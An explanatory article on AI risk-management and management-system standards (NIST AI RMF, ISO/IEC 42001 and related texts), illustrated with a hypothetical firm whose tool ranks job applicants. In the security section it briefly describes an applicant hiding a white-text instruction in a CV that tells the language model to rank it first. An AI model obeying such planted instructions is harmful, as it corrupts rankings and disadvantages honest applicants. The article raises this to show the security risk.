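# AI risk-management and management-system standards: what they require for trustworthy AI, what they leave to operators, and how audits test compliance

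## What these standards are and who applies them

AI risk-management standards set out how an organisation can find, judge and reduce the risks of the artificial intelligence it builds, supplies or uses. The two best known date from 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December. Organisations of any size or sector can apply either document. An organisation that does so is an operator, whether it trains its own models or only uses a tool that somebody else made.

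Both documents name qualities that a trustworthy AI system should have, including safety, security and fairness, but neither gives a figure for how much of each is enough. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, NIST leaves the organisation to define a reasonable one. ISO/IEC 42001, whose text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024), also requires each organisation to draw up its own risk criteria, the rules by which it separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. This leaves open what a customer learns on hearing that an operator follows one of these documents.

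A hypothetical firm sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a vacancy and CVs and gets back an ordered list. Sixty people at the firm take part in the AI life cycle, from design and data preparation to testing and support. The firm buys access to the underlying language model from a larger company. The employers who use the tool are deployers. The applicants had no say in any of this, though a bad ranking harms them most.

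The firm's position in the middle of this arrangement affects how it sees risk. NIST warns that the developer of a general model and an organisation that uses it for a specific purpose can judge its risks differently, and that the organisation may miss risks specific to its use. The model company may have tested whether the model gives dangerous advice, but not whether it marks down candidates for a career break. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats employment as a high-risk field, so the law also bears on the product.

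### Four kinds of document

The AI RMF is a voluntary framework from NIST. It lists outcomes under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and an operator uses the ones that suit its case. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page also offers a companion Playbook and, since July 2024, a Generative AI Profile. A profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use, and this one is relevant because the firm's product is built on a language model. NIST wrote the AI RMF as guidance, so there is no certificate for following it.

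ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI. A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. The standard has the same clause structure as older ISO standards such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI. The underlying method, which ISO (2023) calls Plan-Do-Check-Act, is to set objectives, carry out the processes, check the results and correct what went wrong. Organisations can be certified to the standard, which accounts for most of the market interest in it.

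Other standards are technical and describe how to test or measure something, such as the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. They give operators common terms and methods, so that two laboratories or suppliers reporting the same number mean the same thing. But a measurement method doesn't determine which result is good enough. For example, under the definition of data quality that ISO/IEC 42001 takes from the 5259 series, data have quality when they meet "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", so the definition itself depends on the operator's judgement.

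Auditors, not the firm itself, apply ISO/IEC 42006. Published in July 2025, it adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). An auditor who knows how to check a factory's quality records may not know what to ask about training data.

### Who writes them, and what they cost

ISO's members are national standards bodies, and each decides which technical committees to join. Participating members vote on a committee's drafts, while observing members can comment but not vote. According to the foreword in ISO (2023), the subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 belongs to a joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology.

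ISO's guide to voting sets out how a text became a standard under the rules in force before October 2026. A proposal needed a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them had to support it actively and nominate experts. Those experts then wrote drafts in a working group, acting as individuals rather than national delegates. National bodies commented, the group revised, and the full draft went to all ISO members for a three-month vote, followed by a final two-month vote. To pass either vote, a text needed two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against. A text could therefore become an international standard even if a sizeable minority of countries opposed it.

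The word "international" also has legal weight, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. ISO/IEC (2026) list six principles that a standard's development must satisfy to count as international, including "impartiality and consensus". This process is slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI. Under the single rulebook that ISO and IEC brought into force on 5 October 2026, a project has 36 months to reach approval, and ISO (2026) allows an International Standard one extension of up to 12 more.

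NIST worked faster and kept the pen. It issued a request for information, held three workshops, published two drafts for comment and finished in 18 months. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the result as a "consensus resource" to which more than 240 organisations contributed. But contributors to a NIST document do not vote on it as national bodies vote on an ISO text, and NIST answers to a government. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to take references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change out of the framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* page records the instruction and announces that a revision is in progress. ISO/IEC 42001, meanwhile, contains a requirement that every organisation determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. An operator that applies both documents will soon have to live with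 the difference. (It may also have to live with a new vocabulary: President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" for AI, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported, although NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page still lists the framework under its old name.)

The two routes overlap, because NIST now also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comment and plans to hand over to standards bodies. The first, on public documentation for AI systems, went out for comment in the summer of 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

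NIST's framework is free, while ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001 and 159 for ISO/IEC 42006. For a firm with 60 people working on AI, these prices are trivial compared with the staff time needed to meet ISO/IEC 42001. They matter more to a rejected applicant or a local journalist who wants to know what the certificate on the firm's website means.

### "Shall" and "should"

The drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2021) give certain verbs fixed meanings in ISO texts. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an outsider can verify objectively and an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. "Must" refers to constraints from outside the document, such as the laws of nature or of a particular country.

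ISO/IEC 42001 contains both requirements and optional guidance. "The organization shall determine its roles with respect to these AI systems" is a requirement. If the firm has not worked out whether it is a producer of AI, a provider, a customer of the model company or all three, an auditor can record a nonconformity, the formal finding that an organisation has not met a requirement. A note underneath lists roles that an organisation "can" find it helpful to consider. The firm may ignore that list if it has determined its roles some other way.

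Some documents with an ISO number contain no requirements. ISO and IEC forbid both requirements and recommendations in a Technical Report, which only collects information, so a supplier's claim of "compliance" with one cannot be tested. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, but its committee publishes it before the subject is mature enough, or agreement broad enough, for a full standard. The AI RMF does not fit these categories, because NIST offers outcomes to aim for and does not ask anyone to claim conformity.

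Under the drafting rules, a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract can. Without one, even requirements worded with "shall" bind only those who choose to claim conformity. If a large employer wrote ISO/IEC 42001 into its purchasing terms, for example, a supplier that accepted those terms would have to conform to the standard.

### Checking the organisation or checking the product

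ISO and IEC generally prefer to standardise what a product does. Their drafting rules give the example of a table. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a poor requirement because it excludes better designs, so the standard should instead specify the stability and strength tests the table must pass. Committees should usually specify tests on the finished product rather than requirements for the manufacturing process. They also may not write "sufficiently strong", because inspectors could disagree about what is sufficient.

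It is hard to write an AI standard that way. "The ranking shall be sufficiently fair" breaks the same rule as "sufficiently strong", and to replace it a committee would need an agreed test of fairness with an agreed pass mark. NIST's AI RMF describes a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. A committee can, however, require the organisation to establish risk criteria, assess its risks and keep records of both. An auditor can verify each of these by checking files and interviewing the people responsible. This difference probably helps explain why a process standard arrived first. It cannot be the whole reason that the leading certifiable AI standard is a management-system standard, because such standards existed long before this problem.

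Somebody assessing the firm's product would run the ranking tool on a set of test applications, perhaps identical except for a name or a date of birth, and report how the order changed. Somebody assessing its management system would ask who at the firm is responsible for such tests, what result the firm regards as acceptable, when it last ran them and what it did about any bad results. ISO says that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation manages its AI risks overall, not the details of specific AI applications. The auditor will still see plenty of evidence about the product, because the firm has to assess its system's effects on individuals and society, but the certificate is for the management system. Product certification falls under a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065.

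Employers can easily mistake ISO/IEC 42001 certification for proof that a tool ranks fairly, and a sales team has little reason to correct them.

### Who does the checking

The cheapest way for the firm to claim conformity is to have its managers compare its practice with the standard and sign a statement that it conforms. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to carry out internal audits anyway, and it can hire a consultant to do them. Under the standard, these still count as first-party audits because the consultant works on the firm's behalf.

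A cautious employer may want more than the firm's own assurances and send in its own auditors. This second-party audit lets the employer choose the questions, which is a great advantage. It can ask about its own vacancies and applicants, and it can use the AI RMF as a checklist. But the audit takes time and expertise that a small employer lacks, and the firm would struggle to host one for every customer.

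With independent, or third-party, certification, a firm doesn't need a separate audit for each customer. A certification body, a company or agency separate from both seller and buyer, audits the firm once against ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate that the firm can show to all its customers. ISO itself does not certify firms. The firm chooses and pays the certification body, so a customer might reasonably question how strict the auditors are.

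Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, grants it after examining the certification body. ISO intends certification bodies to follow ISO/IEC 42006 when they audit AI management systems, and accreditation bodies to use it when they assess those certification bodies. An employer that trusts a firm because of its certificate is therefore relying on the certification body that issued it and on that body's accreditation.

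Each party in this chain checks something different, but the firm sets the limits its own product must meet, unless a law, a contract or a determined customer requires different ones. Suppose the firm decides to accept a gap of up to ten percentage points between the rates at which its tool shortlists equally qualified men and women. The certification body checks that the firm has set risk criteria, assessed the tool against them and had the responsible managers accept the remaining risk. The accreditation body checks that the certification body's auditors know enough about AI to judge such evidence.

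## How the documents define trustworthiness

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition comes from their *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a short technical specification that covers all information technology, not just AI. An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology, had derived it by collecting contributions and identifying what they had in common. SC 42, the subcommittee on AI, uses the same definition in its own vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working list where experts tracked how twenty AI documents use each term.

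The notes to the definition in TS 5723 apply it to products, services, data and organisations. "Verifiable" includes both measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. TS 5723 lists fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness, from accountability to usability, but not fairness. These are only examples, because the characteristics that matter depend on the context.

### Whose expectations count

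The definition can't be applied until somebody decides whose expectations count. An employer that buys the ranking tool may expect shortlists much like those its own recruiters would draw up, and the firm can verify that by running the tool on last year's vacancies. A rejected applicant may expect a fair hearing and a reason, which the tool can fail to provide even when it fully satisfies the employer.

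*Fairness, bias and discrimination*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a company that trains a hiring tool on its previous successful hires for a role, all of them men in their mid- to late 40s. The tool could unfairly disadvantage everyone else. But if the company wanted more people like those who had done well, the tool would still meet its expectations, and test results would confirm this. Consulting everyone would not produce a single standard either, because academic research, the ICO says, often finds competing views of fairness among both applicants and HR staff.

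ISO/IEC 42001, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, uses the term "interested party" for anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it or believe themselves affected. Applicants qualify, but the firm determines which interested parties are relevant to its management system, which of their requirements are relevant, and which of those it will address. The guidance in Annex B recommends that the firm evaluate what people expect when the system processes their personal data, and that it consider the specific needs of groups such as elderly people and workers. An auditor could easily show that the firm had skipped this exercise, but would find it harder to object to the firm's conclusions.

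The word "verifiable" narrows the definition further, because it excludes expectations that nobody can check. An applicant's hope of being taken seriously has to be restated as something like "a recruiter reads every application that the tool places in the bottom half". On a literal reading, low expectations also make trustworthiness easier to achieve. Many applicants are used to hearing nothing back, so a tool that gives them no explanation still meets their expectations.

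### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the AI RMF chapter on this subject, names seven characteristics of trustworthy systems but doesn't define trustworthiness in one sentence. It says that such systems often need to respond to many criteria that interested parties value. A revision is in progress, so the wording may change. Several of the chapter's definitions come from TS 5723. The ISO wording in the table also comes from TS 5723, except for the wording on explainability and bias, which comes from ISO/IEC 22989.

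| Characteristic | NIST wording in brief | ISO counterpart | Any number fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use; it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | Same definition of reliability; accuracy is closeness to true or accepted values | No; false positive and false negative rates are suggested measures |
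| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Same definition | No; risks of death or serious injury come first |
| Secure and resilient | Protects confidentiality, integrity and availability; withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully | Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm a system | No; NIST's cybersecurity guidelines apply |
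| Accountable and transparent | Information about the system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it | To be accountable is to be answerable for actions, decisions and performance | No; higher stakes call for stronger practices |
| Explainable and interpretable | Users can learn how the system reached a decision, why, and what it means | Explainability is the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way humans can understand | No; descriptions should suit the user's role and skill |
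| Privacy-enhanced | Norms and practices safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity | Freedom from intrusion into a person's private life or affairs | No; de-identification and aggregation are suggested methods |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination | Bias is a systematic difference in the treatment of people, groups or objects; TS 5723 does not list fairness | No; perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and uses |

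**Valid and reliable.** NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base for the other characteristics. If the firm's product ranks applicants in an order unrelated to how well they would do the job, encrypting the CVs and explaining every score won't make the ranking useful to the employer. However, validity depends on the intended use, and the firm writes the requirements for that use. A tool that reproduces recruiters' prejudices is therefore valid if the requirement is to reproduce their past choices.

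Accuracy and robustness both contribute to validity, though NIST warns that they can conflict. It says accuracy figures should come with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. Two ISO vocabularies published in the same month define robustness differently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the ability to maintain performance under "any circumstances", while TS 5723 changes this to "a variety of circumstances", the version NIST adopted. No real system meets the first definition. ISO/IEC 42001 incorporates the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, so an operator that applies both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework has two definitions of robustness to work with.

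**Safe.** On a narrow reading, missing out on a job does not in itself endanger anyone's life, health or property, so the firm could call its tool safe with some justification, even if it ranked applicants very badly. Where safety does matter, NIST recommends starting safety work early in design, running simulations, monitoring the system in real time and being able to shut it down.

**Secure and resilient.** Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something unexpected, and security adds protection against attacks and the response to them. NIST mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and the theft of models. The firm is more likely to face an applicant who hides an instruction in white text on a CV, telling the language model to rank it first. If that works, every honest applicant below drops a place, so the security flaw also makes the ranking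 less valid and less fair.

**Accountable and transparent.** NIST's diagram shows this characteristic as a vertical box beside all the others. Transparency does not guarantee that a system is accurate, secure or fair, but without it these qualities are difficult to check. Accountability depends on transparency because applicants need information about a ranking to challenge it or know whom to complain to. NIST extends transparency to people who do not realise that they are interacting with an AI system, which would cover applicants whom the employer never told about the tool. NIST also accepts that companies need to protect proprietary information, and the firm's model supplier will probably cite that need.

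NIST distinguishes transparency (what happened in the system), explainability (how the system made a decision) and interpretability (why it made that decision and what it means to the user). In ISO/IEC 22989, explainability covers the "why". A supplier that promises an "explainable" model in the ISO sense is therefore offering roughly what NIST calls interpretability, and a buyer who knows only one of the two documents could easily misread the promise.

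**Privacy-enhanced.** AI systems can infer things that a person never disclosed, so keeping CVs secret isn't enough to protect privacy. A language model might infer from a gap in employment that somebody had been ill or had a child. TS 5723 defines privacy more broadly than its source, an older ISO vocabulary that covered only intrusions resulting from "undue or illegal" gathering and use of data. TS 5723 omits that limit, so its wording covers lawful intrusions too.

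**Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The name refers to managing bias rather than removing it. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, which can lie in datasets, in an organisation's habits and in society at large; computational and statistical bias, often from unrepresentative samples; and human-cognitive bias, which affects how people read a system's output. All three can occur without prejudice. The firm could have all three: training data from an industry that rarely hired women, too few CVs from people over 60, and recruiters who never scroll past the first ten names. Balanced results across groups would not be enough to make the system fair, since it could still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

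ISO's terms are least settled on bias and fairness. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines bias neutrally. Under this definition, every ranking tool is biased, because ranking tools are meant to treat qualified and unqualified people differently. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 page also lists an earlier report that defined bias as "favouritism", and a report on software testing that defined it as the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction". Using that last definition requires already knowing the fair prediction. ISO/IEC 22989 gives bias and fairness a joint subclause under trustworthiness, but the examples in its definition of trustworthiness don't include fairness.

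### The objectives in Annex C

ISO/IEC 42001 has its own list of eleven potential objectives, in Annex C:

- accountability
- AI expertise
- availability and quality of training and test data
- environmental impact
- fairness
- maintainability
- privacy
- robustness
- safety
- security
- transparency and explainability

The Bureau of Indian Standards text marks this annex "informative", so the annex contains no requirements. The text describes its list of objectives as neither exhaustive nor applicable to every organisation, and leaves each organisation to determine which objectives are relevant.

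Much of the annex's list matches NIST's. The additions, such as expertise and maintainability, mostly concern the organisation and its resources rather than how the system behaves. Notably, the annex omits validity, which is the base of NIST's diagram. Robustness comes closest, but the annex describes it as comparable performance on new data and on the training data or typical operations, so a tool that ranks equally badly on both would fit. The entries are also very short, and several only describe a concern. The fairness entry, for example, says only that inappropriate use of automated decision-making can be unfair to particular people or groups.

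Annex B contains two more lists, which an organisation may use as it sees fit. One suggests nine objectives for responsible use, including reliability and accessibility. The other suggests areas of impact on individuals, including human rights and "financial consequences", which would cover the wages an applicant loses through a bad ranking.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the firm to set objectives, document and monitor them, and make them "measurable (if practicable)". Annex C does not prevent the firm from leaving out fairness. But the firm must also determine how its tool may affect individuals, use the result in its risk assessment and take account of applicable requirements, which in hiring will normally include discrimination law. An auditor who found no fairness objective would have good reason to ask how the firm decided on its objectives.

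According to the guidance, an organisation that names fairness as an objective should carry it through its specifications, data collection, training and testing. Each added objective creates more work for the organisation and gives the auditor more to check, so an organisation that wants a quick certificate has an incentive to choose few objectives and word them loosely.

### When characteristics conflict

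NIST says that improving one characteristic of trustworthy AI can weaken another. An organisation may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, or between interpretability and privacy. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness.

Suppose that 400 people apply for a job and 12 of them disclose a disability. The firm wants to know whether its tool shortlists these 12 as often as everyone else. One shortlisting more or less changes their rate by over eight percentage points, so a single vacancy reveals very little. Pooling a year of vacancies would give a steadier figure, but the firm would have to keep sensitive health information for a year. If it deletes the information after each vacancy, it protects the applicants' privacy and loses its best means of discovering that the tool discriminates against them. (Measures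 of fairness can also conflict with one another, which complicates the choice of a test.)

Analysis can show the firm how large such a trade-off is, but NIST explains that analysis can't settle it, because the answer depends on the values involved. NIST asks for a resolution that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable", but doesn't say who should reach it. It wants a broad set of interested parties to inform the decision to deploy a system, and it makes everyone involved jointly responsible for judging whether AI is appropriate for the purpose. The weakness of joint responsibility is that a model company, the firm and an employer can each assume that one of the others has dealt with the problem.

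ISO/IEC 22989, ISO's AI vocabulary, defines a transparent system as one about which stakeholders can get "appropriate information". A note warns that inappropriate disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements, but the definition leaves open the difficult question of what is appropriate.

ISO/IEC 42001 is clearer about who decides. "Designated management" must approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains. Under the guidance, organisations should also identify "interdependences between metrics" when they set performance criteria. In the example, the firm's managers would decide how long to keep the disability data. They may consult applicants first, and the guidance recommends consulting experts, including users, where necessary, but the applicants have no vote. The managers also know that a long retention period may put off customers. Their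 approval would at least be on file, so an auditor, and perhaps later a court, could see who took the decision.

### From words to tests

Some researchers think the definitions leave too much undone. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, argue that work on norms is too poorly connected to work on building systems. Their evidence comes mostly from privacy law, where earlier studies found that developers struggled to relate the legal requirements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to technical choices. They expect the same difficulty under the EU's AI Act. They also note that existing attempts to formalise trustworthy AI lack unambiguous definitions of terms such as transparency. One group of researchers modelled activities and the people who perform them instead of characteristics, because characteristics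 are often poorly defined.

As a remedy, Di Scala and colleagues propose a common language that links what each component of a system does to the characteristics it supports or harms. A recommender system, for instance, might support technical robustness through its consistency but worsen bias by relying too much on popular items. The firm could describe its product using "RankItems", one of the functions they suggest, and learn which characteristics to examine first, but not what result is good enough. The proposal is an initial design in a position paper and still needs to be validated in real cases. Di Scala and colleagues do not want anyone to use the language as a stamp of approval.

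In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) start from the ISO definition and note that governance frameworks typically prescribe no unified set of metrics across different kinds of AI system. They set out eight dimensions of their own: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. They place each test result in a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and estimate its uncertainty. Some failures override the normal scoring. For example, a system that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20% or more is placed in safety band 0, whatever else it does well.

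This shows that people can attach numbers to the ISO definition, but the numbers don't follow from it. Someone affected by the system might reasonably ask why the limit is 20% and not 5%. None of the three overrides concerns fairness, so the failure that matters most to a job applicant would not trigger one. Raza and colleagues take much the same position as NIST on the relative importance of the dimensions. They give no default weights because the right ones depend on context, but they require evaluators who want a combined score to declare and justify their weights before scoring. That rule would help the firm because it stops managers from giving fairness less weight after seeing the fairness results. The framework as a whole still needs testing in practice.

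The standards bodies say they left the levels open on purpose. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), an overview of trustworthiness in AI numbered TR 24028, expressly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness from its scope. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022) is "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". NIST wants people to use their judgement in choosing both the metrics and their thresholds, and says the actions in its framework "do not constitute a checklist" (NIST, 2023). IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "light on detail" and says this will probably suit organisations already developing their own frameworks, but not those that want everything in one document.

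Leaving the definitions open is defensible because the same documents have to serve a hospital, a bank and a firm that ranks CVs, and an error rate that is tolerable in one would be unacceptable in another. A single definition of fairness would also have struggled to win votes from the national bodies of very different societies. But the complaint from Di Scala and colleagues still holds, because a deliberately open definition is as hard for a developer to turn into a test as a careless one. ISO's definition also requires verification, so somebody has to supply whatever the committee left out.

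The case for leaving numerical thresholds open also weakens as the use becomes narrower. A committee writing only about ranking job applicants would know the task and the people affected, so it could at least propose figures. The AI RMF allows for profiles for specific uses like this, but NIST bases even those on the requirements, risk tolerance and resources of the organisation that uses them.

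## Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI RMF gives an operator a structure for deciding how much of each trustworthiness characteristic is enough, and for recording who decided. This structure, which NIST calls the Core, has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern concerns the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to one system at a time. If the firm with the ranking tool launched a product that scheduled interviews, it would keep its policies and roles but map, measure and manage the new product separately.

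| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the operator does | Example of an outcome, in NIST's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, assigns roles, trains staff | "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Establishes the purpose, the setting and who could gain or lose | "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Chooses metrics, tests the system, tracks risks over time | Fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented" |
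| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to go ahead, treats risks, responds to incidents | A determination "whether its development or deployment should proceed" |

Each subcategory describes an outcome but sets no method for reaching it and no figure to meet. For example, MAP 1.5, the fifth subcategory in the first category of Map, calls for an organization to determine and document its risk tolerances. The firm would meet this by documenting its ten-point limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates. It would also meet it with a 40-point limit, although it might then have trouble with discrimination law. The entry does not specify who should determine the limit, or how.

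NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage, though it does not require this order. Users should then repeat the process as the system and its setting change. The firm has 60 people working on AI, so it would probably apply only some of the 72 subcategories.

### Fairness, from Govern to Manage

The firm starts by deciding who is responsible for fairness. Under GOVERN 2.1 it documents roles and lines of communication, and under GOVERN 2.3 its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying the tool. For example, the head of data science might run the fairness tests and the chief executive might decide on each release. This arrangement matters most when a test goes badly, because a data scientist can report that the tool favours men, but it takes somebody senior to hold back a release that the sales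 team has already promised to a customer.

Next, the firm maps the context. MAP 1.1 covers the tool's purpose, the relevant laws and norms, the settings where employers will use it, its users' expectations, its possible effects on individuals, and the firm's own assumptions. The firm might assume, for example, that recruiters read well beyond the top of the list. That is false for an employer with 3,000 applicants and two recruiters, where a low rank amounts to a rejection. The firm then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact under MAP 5.1. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team.

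By the end of this work, the firm should know enough to make what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. It could drop a bad idea at this stage, before paying for any tests. It will also have written down its risk tolerance, in this case the ten points.

The firm selects metrics under MEASURE 1.1, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure. MEASURE 2.11 then calls for it to evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function", so risks that the firm missed during mapping may also go untested. If the firm considered only bias against women when it mapped the context, it could carry out MEASURE 2.11 without testing how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

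MEASURE 1.3 calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both to help assess the tool. NIST also says test processes should include measures of uncertainty and comparisons with performance benchmarks. For help designing a test, the firm can look outside the framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft published in August 2026 that sets out a four-stage method for building custom evaluations. Like the framework, this method leaves organisations to set their own test objectives.

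Suppose the firm runs its tool on last year's vacancies, and the tool shortlists 30% of the qualified men and 18% of the equally qualified women. The 12-point gap exceeds the firm's limit, but the firm has still met MEASURE 2.11 because it evaluated fairness and documented the result. The wording for some other characteristics is stricter. MEASURE 2.5 calls for the operator to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and MEASURE 2.6 calls for the operator to demonstrate that it is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. NIST does not explain the difference, which may reflect how little agreement there is on what a fair system would have to demonstrate.

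The bad result has consequences only under Manage. MANAGE 1.1 calls for a decision on whether the tool achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. For risks that the firm considers high priority, MANAGE 1.3 calls for a documented response and gives four options:

- **Mitigating.** The firm changes how the tool scores career breaks, then repeats the test.
- **Avoiding.** The firm withdraws the tool from the kinds of job where the gap is widest.
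- **Transferring.** The firm writes a contract that makes employers liable for discrimination claims. This protects the firm but does nothing for the women whom the tool ranks too low.
- **Accepting.** The chief executive signs a statement that the firm will live with 12 points, which in practice raises the limit.

NIST does not rank these options, but it asks operators to consider non-AI alternatives (MANAGE 2.1) and to have a way to switch off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use (MANAGE 2.4). The firm could comply with every entry here and still release the tool with the 12-point gap if its executives took responsibility and the file recorded that they had.

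The people affected by that gap have a small role in the process. Under MANAGE 1.4, the firm documents the remaining risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", which for the ranking tool means employers and their recruiters. NIST defines end users as those who use a system for specific purposes and puts affected individuals in a separate group, so on a literal reading the firm need not document the remaining risk to applicants. MEASURE 3.3 does more for applicants, calling for processes through which affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes. Under MANAGE 4.3, the firm also tells them about incidents and errors. To gauge how seriously the firm takes the framework, an employer could ask how many appeals the firm has received and what happened to them.

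### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance

NIST gives several reasons for letting operators set their own risk limits. Acceptable risk is "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". Tolerances also vary with an organisation's priorities and resources, and they shift over time as policies and norms change. Businesses, governments, academics and civil society are still debating how to weigh harms against costs and benefits. NIST concedes that, while such problems remain unsolved, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts.

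NIST warns that trying to eliminate all negative risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and those that try may waste scarce resources. The operator has to set its own risk tolerance where no law or guideline sets one, and the rest of the procedure depends on that tolerance.

The framework sets one upper limit on risk. If a system presents unacceptable risk, NIST says that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the operator can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples are imminent significant impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. The framework does not settle disagreements over which harms are severe, such as might arise between a job applicant whom a faulty tool has rejected from 50 vacancies and the firm using the tool.

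NIST's reasons explain why it could not publish one number for all AI, but they don't fully justify leaving the number to the operator. NIST treats tolerance as a readiness to bear risk for the sake of one's own objectives, which suits a company that risks its own money. When the firm accepts a 12-point gap, however, it does so for its own objectives, and most of the risk falls on women looking for work. NIST lists affected individuals among the additional AI actors, but no subcategory gives them a say in setting the limit. Under MEASURE 1.3, operators consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a firm with a high tolerance has less reason to consult the people who might object to that tolerance.

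The firm could reply that its tool only has to be better than the recruiters it assists. NIST agrees that risk management for systems that augment or replace human work needs some baseline for comparison, but says that baselines are hard to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. If the employer's recruiters had shortlisted women at a rate 15 percentage points below that of equally qualified men, the tool's 12-point gap would be an improvement. But the tool would apply that same gap at every employer that bought it, whereas the gap would have varied among human recruiters.

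### The Playbook

NIST publishes an online companion, the AI RMF Playbook, which suggests actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. It is meant to help an operator turn an entry such as "fairness and bias are evaluated" into tasks for particular members of staff. The firm can pick the suggestions that fit a hiring tool, turn them into internal guidance, and share it with others.

The Playbook, like the framework, is voluntary. An operator can ignore all its suggestions and achieve the outcomes by other means, so a missing Playbook action isn't in itself a failure. A completed action doesn't prove much either, because the suggestion may not have suited the system. NIST planned to update the Playbook more often than the framework and committed to reviewing comments on it twice a year, so a firm that bases its procedures on the Playbook should record the date of the copy it used.

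### Showing alignment without a certificate

NIST does not issue certificates for the AI RMF, so a firm that says it is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is reporting its own assessment. The phrase has no fixed meaning, because users may choose which subcategories to apply. Two suppliers could make the same claim after working on almost entirely different parts of the Core.

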